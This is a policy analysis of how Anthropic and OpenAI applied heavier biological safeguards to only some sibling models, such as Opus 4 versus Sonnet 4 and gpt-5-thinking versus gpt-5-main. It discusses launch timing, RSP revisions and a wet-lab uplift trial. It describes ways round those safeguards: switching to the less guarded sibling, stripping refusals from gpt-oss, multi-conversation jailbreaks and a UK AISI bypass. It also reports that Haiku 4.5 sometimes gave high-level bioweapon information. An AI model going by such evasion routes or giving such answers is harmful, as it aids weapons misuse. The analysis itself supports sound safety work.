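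The share could also change for reasons unrelated to biology. On 8 August, Willison quoted an update in which Altman said the router had been broken for part of launch day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI was adjusting how the router chose between models and making it easier to turn on thinking manually, and it planned to double the message limits for Plus. Each of these changes was meant to improve the product but could also move questions from an unmonitored model to a monitored one.

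Altman's figures measure the share of users rather than the share of traffic, however, so a person who sends one message to a reasoning model counts the same as a person who sends 50. Suppose 1,000 Plus users each send ten messages a day, 240 of them use a reasoning model, and a reasoning answer takes ten times as much computation as a fast one. The message counts and the factor of ten are invented.

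| What the 240 users do | Reasoning share of messages | Reasoning share of computation |
|---|---|---|
| Send one of their ten messages to a reasoning model | 2.4% | 20% |
| Send all ten to a reasoning model | 24% | 76% |
| Send 30 messages each, all to a reasoning model | 49% | 90% |

The same 24% of users could therefore account for a fortieth of all messages or for half of them. People who want a reasoning model are probably heavier users than average, which suggests a higher share. But a person may use the reasoning model for one hard question and the fast model for everything else.

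The usage limits on gpt-5-thinking applied only when users chose the model themselves, so they do not show how much it was used in total. Neowin's *GPT-5 upgrade sparks backlash from ChatGPT Plus users over new usage limits* reported that automatic switches by the router did not count toward the limits. The share of messages is the better guide to how much monitoring the split avoided, because OpenAI does not describe its monitors as reading the model's hidden reasoning.

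Altman's figures also leave out API traffic and the Pro and business plans, whose users probably relied on reasoning more. On launch day Altman wrote, in a post that BGR reproduced, that GPT-5 was already handling over two billion tokens a minute through the API. That rate comes to nearly three trillion a day. Some of those tokens may have gone to the nano or fast models, but the main API product was in the heavier tier. The estimate of one in ten is therefore reasonable for ChatGPT users on the free and Plus plans, but probably much too low for GPT-5 as a whole.

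Anthropic published no comparable figures for Claude. All free use of Claude fell in the lighter tier, as did paid use of Sonnet 4.

### Did biological safeguards delay either launch?

There is no public report that biological safeguards delayed Claude 4 or GPT-5. Neither company has published its internal schedule, though, so a short delay could have gone unnoticed.

Anthropic held back Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Claude 4, for ten days. In February 2025, members of its Frontier Red Team received results from a controlled trial suggesting that the forthcoming model could help terrorists make biological weapons. Hvylya, a Ukrainian outlet summarising a TIME investigation, reports that they studied the results for hours and still could not tell whether the model was safe. Anthropic eventually released it under ASL-2.

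That episode shows that an unresolved test result can delay a launch. Anthropic had no sibling model to release on time while it reached a decision on Sonnet 3.7. Afterwards, the company decided to give its next most advanced model ASL-3 protection regardless, so it could release that model without first settling the biological question. Anthropic has not said that the delay led to this decision. Fortune (2025) reported on launch day that the company did not say what had triggered the move to ASL-3, and the reasons Anthropic gave were about readiness.

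GPT-5 arrived roughly when people expected it. According to Android Authority, Altman confirmed in July that the model was close to release, and a later report pointed to August. Business customers on the Team plan got it on launch day, while OpenAI told Enterprise and Edu customers to expect it the following week. That wait applied to GPT-5 as a whole, not just to the reasoning model, so it was probably unrelated to the biological safeguards. Altman said the rollout to other users was slower because of the size of the change.

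Neither company has publicly given a commercial reason for splitting its launch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, came closest when discussing the RSP in general. TIME paraphrased him as saying that Anthropic could improve safety practices across the industry if it showed that it could constrain itself "without taking an economic hit". A company with that aim would have reason to apply its heaviest safeguards only where its policy required them. But he was not talking about Sonnet 4, and a general interest in avoiding losses is weak evidence about why Anthropic left that model at ASL-2.

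### How much had the companies prepared?

Both companies had most of their safeguards well before the launches that needed them.

| When | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | publishes its planned ASL-3 safeguards | |
| January 2025 | publishes its research on the classifiers | |
| February 2025 | releases Sonnet 3.7, then chooses ASL-3 for its next most advanced model | |
| April 2025 | | puts biological monitors on o3 and o4-mini |
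| May 2025 | revises the RSP on the 14th and releases Claude 4 on the 22nd | |
| July 2025 | | releases ChatGPT agent with High safeguards |
| August 2025 | | releases GPT-5 on the 7th |

The ASL-3 plans in Anthropic's policy log came seven months before the release of Opus 4, and the decision to use ASL-3 came about three months before it. The last three months alone would probably not have been enough for all the work, which included the classifiers and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic and the security company HackerOne organised outside attacks on the classifiers running on Sonnet 3.7. These attacks and other red-teaming found a small number of jailbreaks that might have worked, and Anthropic identified remedies for them.

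Choosing ASL-3 in advance also let Anthropic release Opus 4 while it was still evaluating whether the model needed that level. Anthropic only had to rule out the need for ASL-4, which was much easier.

OpenAI had even less to build, because it reused the monitoring models from ChatGPT agent for GPT-5 and "did not conduct additional testing on these mitigations". The accuracy figures in the GPT-5 system card are the same ones reported for the agent. This saved some work, but it relied on the monitors classifying GPT-5's answers as accurately as the agent's. They may be less accurate on GPT-5's answers, because its safe-completions are probably harder to classify than plain refusals.

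OpenAI did test the monitors and model together. In one exercise, 19 people with biology doctorates spent ten days looking for jailbreaks through the API. They reported 46 after about 380 hours of work, and OpenAI considered three of these specific enough to be of practical use to someone developing a biological weapon. It said its monitor would have blocked all three. The research organisation FAR.AI spent 80 hours on similar work and found no jailbreak that got past every layer and still produced high-quality answers. These tests make reusing the monitors much easier to defend, but they did not measure how often the system blocked legitimate biology.

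Testers at the UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer. On launch day, OpenAI wrote that the jailbreak "is being patched", and that anyone using it would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. OpenAI also planned to strengthen, after deployment, some of the weak points that FAR.AI had found. It therefore kept its launch date partly by leaving some repairs until after release. Its framework allows this because safeguards with known holes can still meet its standard, which is to sufficiently minimise the risk.

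The date on one test version also suggests that OpenAI did not wait for a firm finding on capability. SecureBio's results label the helpful-only version of gpt-5-thinking "July 26", twelve days before the launch. If the label is the version's date, SecureBio tested it in less than two weeks. A result that late would have been a problem if the launch had depended on showing that the model was below High. But OpenAI had decided to treat it as High anyway, so a worrying result might not have changed the safeguards.

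OpenAI had new work to do on API controls. It also launched before its access programme for vetted scientists was finished, which left a gap in the product range.

### Did Anthropic make its requirements easier?

The freelance journalist Garrison Lovely (2025), in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, argued on launch day that Anthropic had dropped a promise that stood in the way of releasing Opus 4. In the first version of the RSP, from September 2023, Anthropic committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The version in force in May 2025 did not specify the ASL-4 safeguards, yet Anthropic released Opus 4 under ASL-3.

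An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was outdated. Since a revision in October 2024, the spokesperson said, the levels had referred to sets of safeguards, and the company no longer had to define the next set in advance. After the article came out, Anthropic added that its current policy did define the capability thresholds for ASL-4. Evan Hubinger, who led the company's stress-testing team and was writing in a personal capacity, called a similar charge "false" for the same reason and pointed out that Anthropic had tested Opus 4 against those thresholds before release.

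Lovely replied that Anthropic had committed to more than thresholds in 2023. It had also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model approaching the next level, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The current policy did not set these out in detail. Lovely also complained that the main list of changes on Anthropic's website omitted the dropped commitment, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page included it. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy whenever it liked, since changes need the board's approval and consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

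Anthropic had thresholds for ASL-4 and tested against them, so it had some idea of what the next level of danger would look like when it released Opus 4. But it had promised more than that in 2023, and a reader of its list of changes could easily have missed that Anthropic had dropped the promise. One commenter on the article pointed out that ASL-3 was only a precaution for Opus 4, so it was unclear whether the model would have triggered the old commitment.

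The dropped promise is a fairly weak explanation for the launch date. If the spokesperson was right about October 2024, Anthropic made the change seven months before Claude 4 and before it had released Sonnet 3.7. The company could presumably have written a provisional definition of ASL-4 in that time if it had needed one.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard, and this change is harder to dismiss. In a comment under the article, Lovely called it "a more significant walkback" than the one the article covered. The obvious suspicion is that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one, and that without the change the company would have had to postpone Opus 4 or break its policy. The change could also be innocent, because companies often revise a standard shortly before they first apply it, when they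 find out which parts are unclear or impractical. Anthropic has not published enough about its security at the time for an outsider to tell which explanation is right.

Even if the suspicion is right, the split did not protect Opus 4's launch date, because Opus 4 was the model that had to meet the ASL-3 standard. Sonnet 4 needed only ASL-2 security and could have launched on 22 May under either version of the rule.

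OpenAI does not seem to have changed its written requirements just before GPT-5, since its framework dated from April. Lovely cited an April *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's time for safety testing had shrunk from months to days. That would be an easing in practice, but the report came out well before GPT-5 and does not cover the model's biological tests.

### What would have happened without a split?

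Without the split, Anthropic would most likely have put both Claude 4 models under ASL-3, because it could not yet clear Opus 4 for ASL-2. The ten days it spent on Sonnet 3.7 are a poor guide to how long clearing Opus 4 would have taken, because Opus 4 was more capable and its results were more worrying.

If Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to both Claude 4 models, it would probably still have launched them on or close to 22 May. The classifiers already worked on Sonnet 3.7, and many of the security controls covered the whole company. The split also added work before the launch, because Anthropic had to rule out ASL-3 capability in Sonnet 4.

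Anthropic could also have kept its product range without the split, but at a higher cost. The January 2025 estimate of 23.7% more computing was for a Sonnet model priced the same as Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had passed on an increase of that size in full, Sonnet 4 would have cost about $3.70 and $18.50 per million tokens instead of $3 and $15. It could not have passed the increase on to free users. Both they and Sonnet 4's paying customers would also have had some harmless biology questions blocked. Avoiding these effects was the clearest benefit Anthropic got from the split, but it mattered more for margins and convenience than for whether Anthropic could sell the model.

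Anthropic could probably have put the classifiers on Sonnet 4, but it is less certain that the company could have done so for all of the model's users on the same day. That depends on its spare computing capacity and Sonnet 4's share of its traffic, and Anthropic has published neither figure.

The split gave Anthropic the option of releasing Sonnet 4 alone if the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 ran late. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the policy of the time, which committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. If both models had been under ASL-3, a problem with the classifiers would have delayed the free plan and the cheaper API model too. After the Sonnet 3.7 delay, managers would have had good reason to value the option of releasing Sonnet 4 separately, but Anthropic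 finished the safeguards in time and never had to use it.

OpenAI had more freedom, because the evidence it published did not require it to treat any GPT-5 model as High. It could almost certainly have launched the same models on the same day without the split, with voluntary monitoring like o3's, if it had judged gpt-5-thinking in August as it had judged the similarly capable o3 in April.

OpenAI could also have extended the monitors to every model in ChatGPT. The estimate from Altman's figures implies that this would have meant monitoring about ten times as many free and Plus users. The computing load would have risen less than tenfold if people were already putting their harder biology questions to the reasoning model, because the more compute-intensive monitor is used only on biology content. OpenAI already had the software, but it is much less certain that it had the computing capacity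 in August 2025, given that it was having trouble rolling out GPT-5 at all. A slower rollout seems more likely than a later launch date, but OpenAI has published nothing that would show which would have happened.

The split protected OpenAI less than it protected Anthropic. Anthropic could sell Sonnet 4 as a complete product without Opus 4, but OpenAI had built GPT-5 in ChatGPT around a router that needed a reasoning model for hard questions. If the monitors had not been ready, OpenAI could have released gpt-5-main and kept o3 as the reasoning model for a while, but GPT-5 would have launched without its most capable part.

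## Could someone misuse the less protected sibling instead?

When a developer adds extra safeguards to only some of the models it releases together, an attacker can use the others. In May 2025, anyone with a paid Claude plan could choose Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4. ChatGPT's router made the choice less direct, but developers could call OpenAI's fast model by name through the API. If the less protected model is nearly as useful to an attacker as the more protected one, the extra safeguards achieve very little.

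### The substitution argument

1. The heavier tier's safeguards stop an attacker from getting help from the stronger model, at least most of the time.
2. The attacker can then take the same questions to the lighter sibling at almost no cost.
3. The lighter sibling gives some help, though less than the stronger model could have given.
4. The extra safeguards therefore remove only the difference between what the stronger model would have given without them and what the weaker model gives in practice.

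The second step is easy to accept because Anthropic itself has recommended switching models. *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, an Anthropic help page for a later model with ASL-3 protections, suggests that users whose legitimate questions trigger the filters continue the conversation with Sonnet 4, which "may be able to help". Anthropic also suggests that developers have their software automatically retry blocked requests with Sonnet 4.

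Anthropic meant the advice to switch to Sonnet 4 for people whom the filters had stopped by mistake, which can happen with harmless material such as encoded text. These users lose little by switching, but an attacker can follow the same advice. The advice is hard to defend unless Sonnet 4 was too weak to be dangerous.

An attacker who tries the more protected model before switching to its sibling risks a ban for the first attempt. Someone who starts with the less protected one avoids the dedicated monitors.

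### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose each model has a score for how useful it is to an attacker, from 0 (no better than a web search) to 100, and the stronger model scores 60. Ordinary refusals have a 20% chance of stopping the attacker over a whole project, and the heavier safeguards have a 90% chance. The expected help from a model is its score multiplied by the chance that the attacker isn't stopped. The attacker uses whichever model has the higher expected help.

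If neither model has extra safeguards, the attacker uses the stronger one and can expect 60 × 0.8 = 48 points of help. Heavier safeguards on both models cut that to 60 × 0.1 = 6, a reduction of 42 points. The table shows how much of that reduction is achieved when only one model has the heavier safeguards.

| Lighter sibling's score | Expected help from it | Attacker's best option under the split | Share of the 42-point reduction achieved |
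|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 100% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 76% |
| 40 | 32 | 32 | 38% |
| 55 | 44 | 44 | 10% |

If the less protected model scores 5, an attacker does better to keep trying the guarded one, so giving the two models different safeguards doesn't reduce safety. At a score of 55, leaving that model less protected almost defeats the purpose of guarding the other.

Let *H* and *L* be the scores of the heavier and lighter siblings, and *h* and *l* the chances that their safeguards stop the attacker. The split gives the attacker no advantage if *L*(1 − *l*) is at most *H*(1 − *h*), or equivalently, if *L*/*H* is at most (1 − *h*)/(1 − *l*). Here that limit is 0.1/0.8, so the lighter sibling can be at most one-eighth as useful as the heavier one.

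The limit on how useful the lighter sibling can be to an attacker gets stricter as the heavier safeguards improve. If the heavier safeguards stopped half of attackers, the lighter sibling could be five-eighths as useful as the guarded model before the difference in safeguards added any risk. If they stopped 99%, it could be only one-eightieth as useful. Better safeguards never help the attacker, but once the lighter sibling is the easier route, improving the guarded model's safeguards doesn't reduce the risk any further.

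Anthropic's planning trial gives a rough idea of where Claude 4 might fall. People with Opus 4 scored 38 points more than the controls, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 17 points more. With those gains as the usefulness scores and the same invented blocking chances, the split would achieve 63% of the possible reduction in expected help. That is a substantial benefit, but an attacker would still get more than three times as much expected help as under full protection. The estimate is also uncertain because the trial had small groups and used an older snapshot of Sonnet 4.

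The example also assumes that half as much help is half as dangerous, which may be wrong. A plan with one fatal error fails however good the rest of it is, and every plan in Anthropic's trial contained critical failures. Suppose an attacker needs at least 50 points of help to have any chance. The split then works if the less protected sibling scores 40, because that sibling adds no danger, but fails if it scores 55.

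Capability thresholds such as CBRN-3 make most sense if danger rises sharply once a model reaches a certain level of capability. On that view, the argument that attackers could use Sonnet 4 instead of Opus 4 succeeds only if Anthropic was wrong to judge Sonnet 4 below the threshold. But attackers start with different skills and need different amounts of help, so the danger across all of them probably rises more gradually. A model below the threshold can therefore still make the other model's safeguards less effective.

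The attacker in the example uses one model at a time, but Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) showed in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* that people can misuse models together even when each is safe on its own.

### How well did the lighter siblings refuse?

The less protected siblings had refusal training, but it worked differently in the two launches. Anthropic used StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, to test its models against jailbreaks written by another model. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which at least one jailbreak worked. Anthropic tested Opus 4 without its ASL-3 safeguards.

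| Model | Standard mode | Extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.95% | 10.22% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 18.21% | 2.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.71% | 2.24% |

In standard mode, Sonnet 4 was much harder to jailbreak than Opus 4. An attacker who switched to Sonnet 4 would therefore have had a less capable model that was at least as good at refusing, which makes the different safeguard levels easier to justify.

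The pattern was the opposite in GPT-5, where the model without biological monitors, gpt-5-main, was also the one whose training failed more often. On jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, OpenAI found that gpt-5-main gave unsafe answers 6.6% of the time, compared with 0.5% for gpt-5-thinking. On jailbreak prompts about violence, the rates were 5.2% and 0.1%. GPT-4o had done about as well as gpt-5-main in OpenAI's comparison, so the weakness was not new.

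Neither company designed these tests around biology, and both used known jailbreak techniques. A persistent attacker may invent new ones or spread a project over many conversations. Anthropic also found that long conversations, and conversations presented as research or education, sometimes led all its models to give answers that were not clearly harmless. A model could help an attacker most with long projects, so a low failure rate on single prompts is only modestly reassuring.

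There is better evidence about persistent attacks on the more protected model, gpt-5-thinking. Testers on the Gray Swan platform made 28,367 attempts to get weapons-related answers from it and submitted 277 high-quality jailbreaks, a success rate of about 1%. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples and found that its monitor would have blocked 58 of them. It considered the other two grading errors. The system also blocked people attempting jailbreaks about once every four messages. OpenAI published no similar exercise for gpt-5-main, so there is no figure for how often a persistent attacker would have succeeded with that model, which is the most important number for the substitution argument.

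Anthropic has since built model switching into its products. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Claude Opus 5.5 passes flagged dual-use biology questions to the less capable Opus 5, which has biological safeguards similar to those on the earlier Opus 4.8. A scientist can still get an answer from Opus 5, but an attacker who switches to it still faces safeguards.

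### Could an attacker go to another developer?

An attacker could also use a model from another developer. SecureBio's tests for the GPT-5 launch included xAI's Grok 4, which scored 45.8% on the text-only version of the Virology Capabilities Test, almost the same as gpt-5-thinking's 46.0%. Grok 4 did better than gpt-5-thinking on molecular biology (51.7% against 48.0%) and much worse on World-Class Biology (37.4% against 47.6%). SecureBio noted that other leading models trailed OpenAI's on the long virology design task, so the alternatives may have been weaker on the work that matters most.

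Suppose an attacker in the worked example could get 30 points of help from another company's model. Fully protecting both siblings would then reduce the attacker's help from 48 points to 30, not to 6. A split in which the less protected sibling gives 20 points of help would achieve the same reduction, because the attacker would use the other company's model instead.

The availability of competing models makes it easier to defend releasing a less protected sibling, but it also makes the stronger model's heavier safeguards less valuable. If every developer defended the split this way, none would have much reason to add safeguards first.

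### gpt-oss, the model anyone could download

OpenAI itself released one of the alternatives, the gpt-oss models, two days before GPT-5. Anyone can download their weights, retrain them, and run them on a computer where OpenAI cannot monitor conversations or ban users. OpenAI therefore needed to know whether an attacker could turn the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, into a High-capability model.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this by retraining the model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars for computing. They removed the model's refusals without making it less capable, then trained it to work on biology problems with a web browser, using OpenAI's own training methods and both public and internal data.

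The retrained gpt-oss-120b beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biological tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 on average. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High capability in biology even after this retraining.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese models to see how much the release would add to what attackers could already download: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. On most tests, at least one of these already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The main exception was TroubleshootingBench, on which gpt-oss was significantly better. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could get from those. They concluded that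 gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was available.

This work is careful, but its reassurance depends on OpenAI's decision in April to rate o3 below High. Within one week in August, OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking with its heaviest biological safeguards and gpt-oss as downloadable weights that it could never monitor or withdraw. Both were near o3's level. OpenAI could reply that it gave GPT-5 the safeguards mainly to prepare for stronger updates, and that the downloaded weights would not improve in the same way. That explains the difference in policy, but an attacker could still choose gpt-oss over gpt-5-thinking.

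Most novices could not do this retraining. Wallace and colleagues point out that even assembling the training data probably takes more expertise than a novice has. Removing refusals is easier, though, and people have publicly shared "uncensored" versions of many open models. So a novice could plausibly get a version of gpt-oss that does not refuse, but is less likely to get one also trained for biology.

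This weakens the substitution argument against GPT-5's split. Adding monitors to gpt-5-main would have achieved less if blocked users could have switched to a free model with no monitors or refusals. How much less is unclear without biological results for gpt-5-main.

### A trial in a real laboratory

All these comparisons assume that a model with a higher score on biological tests gives a person more help. Hong and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

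The participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, from late June to late August 2025. They had safety training and a short course on using language models, but no instruction in the laboratory techniques. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus, which together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two tasks were measuring liquids with a pipette and measuring RNA.

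Participants in the model group could use Opus 4, Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's models, including o3. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so they had Opus 4 without the main safeguard that set it apart from Sonnet 4.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | One-sided P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
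| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Access to the models did not significantly improve completion of the core tasks, the main outcome Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. No single task showed a significant difference among all participants either. Cell culture came closest, and the difference was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. That result deserves some caution because they tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

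The models seemed to help people start tasks more than finish them. When Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In a later analysis of all five tasks combined, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This result is most consistent with a modest benefit, but it doesn't rule out a small harm or a large improvement.

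The participants' records suggest why strong test scores did not carry over. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, errors a novice might not notice. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because a video can show what healthy cells or good technique look like. Four in ten people in the model group never uploaded an image to a model, so more skilled users might have got more help.

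### What the trial implies for each tier

The trial is reassuring about the less protected models. Participants could use Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4, o3 and Gemini, and access to these models did not clearly improve performance on the core tasks. Sonnet 4 alone would probably not have helped more. The same reasoning applies less strongly to gpt-5-main, because GPT-5 became available with only about two weeks of the trial left.

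It also weakens the case for the stricter safeguards, since Opus 4 was available without its classifiers throughout. In the worked example, both siblings' scores would be lower than written tests suggest. The split would then reduce safety less, but the extra safeguards would also prevent less harm.

The trial does not measure the gap between siblings, because participants could switch freely among models. A better test would give one group Opus 4 and another Sonnet 4. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for the research organisation METR (2026) that adding another model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants, because most of the costs are fixed. The trial cost $1.9 million. But a comparison of siblings would need many more people. If 6.6% of one group completes the core tasks, a standard calculation shows that each group would need about 250 people for an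 80% chance of detecting a doubling. The difference between siblings could easily be smaller than a doubling, and detecting it would then require even more people.

The result on the core tasks cannot show that ASL-3 was unnecessary. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would succeed. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The RSP required Anthropic to rule out a dangerous level of help before choosing ASL-2, and a trial that could easily have missed a doubling does not rule that out.

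The trial also covered only part of the danger. Participants did not have to set up a laboratory, acquire materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. All of them were novices, whereas OpenAI had also prepared its GPT-5 safeguards in case a model could help experts. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

Still, the result should lower estimates of the risk from mid-2025 models. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them, and several people lowered their risk estimates after seeing the results, according to METR. A much larger effect would have been a serious warning. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future trial with twice the likelihood of a human-caused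 outbreak. Hong and colleagues' estimate for a typical task is well below fivefold.

Neither company could have used these results when it launched its models, because the trial ended two weeks after GPT-5's release and the paper appeared in February 2026. Righetti thinks this mismatch is unavoidable because a good trial takes months, while a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. He argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial finds an urgent need for them, and use the early deployment to reduce mistaken refusals. Both companies gave a similar reason for guarding their stronger models.

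Righetti's approach also allows a developer to release a model with lighter safeguards while it waits for better evidence, provided that misuse is unlikely in the meantime and the safeguards can be tightened later. Anthropic and OpenAI could both have tightened the safeguards on their less protected siblings, but OpenAI could not do this for copies of gpt-oss that people had already downloaded.

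## How long did the line between siblings last?

An attacker gains much less by switching to a sibling model once that model has the same safeguards. Anthropic put its next Sonnet model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, under ASL-3 on 29 September 2025, 130 days after it had released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. OpenAI first treated one of its fast models as High in biology when it released GPT-5.5 Instant on 5 May 2026, 271 days after releasing GPT-5.

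The table lists each company's cheaper models and the stronger siblings relevant to the comparison. The Claude entries come from the summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026). CB-1, the label in the later rows, is roughly the chemical and biological part of the CBRN-3 threshold, which Anthropic renamed when it revised its policy in 2026.

| Released | Model | Biological level | Difference from siblings |
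|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | ASL-2 | Opus 4 at ASL-3 |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | ASL-3 | Sonnet 4 still at ASL-2 |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-main | not treated as High | gpt-5-thinking treated as High |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ASL-3 | same level as Opus 4.1 |
| October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASL-2 | Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1 at ASL-3 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | ASL-3 | Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 |
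| From November 2025 | GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 Instant | not treated as High, as OpenAI later implied | GPT-5.1's reasoning model treated as High |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | ASL-3 | same level |
| 5 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | High | same level as GPT-5.5 |
| 3 June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | High | vetted users only, no real-time blocking |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CB-1 | one model with two sets of safeguards |
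| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | CB-1 | narrower biology filters than Fable 5 |
| 26 June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | new classifiers named for Sol and Terra only |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 | narrower biology filters than Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 | same broad biology filters as Fable 5 |
| September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | CB-1 | narrower biology filters than Opus 5.5 |
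| October 2026 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | CB-1 | narrower biology filters than Opus 5.5 |

The gaps depend partly on when each company happened to release a new model. For example, Anthropic lists no Haiku model between October 2025 and October 2026. One released in between might have needed the heavier level sooner.

### Sonnet caught up in four months

Anthropic updated Opus 4 before its sibling, Sonnet 4. The company's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the new model, Opus 4.1, as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. Anthropic kept it at ASL-3 as a precaution. Its policy did not require new tests for such a small change, but the company ran automated tests anyway and found biological scores close to those of Opus 4.

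Sonnet 4.5 was a much bigger step. The table compares it with the earlier models on matching tests. Anthropic's rule-in threshold for the long virology tasks was still 0.8.

| Test | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Long virology task 2 | 0.635 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Virology image test | above experts | 41.1% | 42.9% | 39.7% |
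| Creative biology | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Short computational tasks clearly below the limit | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

Anthropic's figures for the same model vary a little between system cards. Opus 4, for example, scored 0.72 on the second virology task in the May card and 0.75 in the September card. Anthropic did not use a helpful-only version of Opus 4.1 for that task, which can explain its low score.

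Sonnet improved most on the long virology tasks, which had separated Opus 4 from Sonnet 4 in May. On the image test, which mostly measures knowledge, Sonnet 4.5 scored slightly lower than either Opus model. This pattern supports the view that the siblings had differed in how much of a long project they could complete, and it suggests that such an advantage does not last long.

Sonnet 4.5 also passed the rule-in threshold on both virology tasks, while Opus 4 had passed it on only one. Anthropic still said it had not determined whether Sonnet 4.5 had definitively crossed the CBRN-3 threshold, and again called ASL-3 a "precautionary, provisional action". It ran no planning trial or expert red-teaming for the model. It relied on automated tests and a comparison with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, reasoning that a model with similar or better scores needed the same protection.

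Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in May partly because of how it compared with Opus 4, and in September it put Sonnet 4.5 at ASL-3 based on a comparison with the same model. Anthropic had never established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, so Sonnet 4.5's level was based on a precaution taken for Opus 4. This is a reasonable way to make a cautious decision quickly, but the end of the split between Opus and Sonnet is not evidence that Opus 4 or Sonnet 4.5 was dangerous.

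The short gap between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 shows that Anthropic's clearance of the Sonnet line was useful for only one model, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong about Sonnet 4. The RSP's margin for ASL-2 models covered later enhancements such as fine-tuning. Sonnet 4.5 was probably more than an enhanced Sonnet 4, because its training data ran to July 2025, four months later than Sonnet 4's.

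### The line moved down to Haiku

About two weeks after Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, at ASL-2. The Claude 4.5 models were also split between safeguard levels, one model size lower than in May, although Anthropic released them on different days.

Anthropic based this decision on automated rule-out tests of the final model. It found that Haiku 4.5 performed about as well as Sonnet 4 and remained "well below ASL-3 thresholds". On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic adds that Haiku 4.5 scored below Sonnet 4 in most test categories and slightly above it in one.

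The comparison is only as reliable as the original decision on Sonnet 4, which depended largely on expert red-teaming and a planning trial. Haiku 4.5 underwent neither. Given the two models' similar automated scores, experts would probably have judged them alike, but using one cleared model to clear another risks gradual drift, a risk Anthropic had recognised.

Haiku 4.5's behaviour also gives some reason for caution. In tests with plainly harmful requests, Anthropic found that it occasionally gave high-level information about biological weapons where the older Haiku 3.5 had refused. Anthropic said the answers were not nearly detailed enough to be harmful, but ASL-2 did not require real-time classifiers that could catch them.

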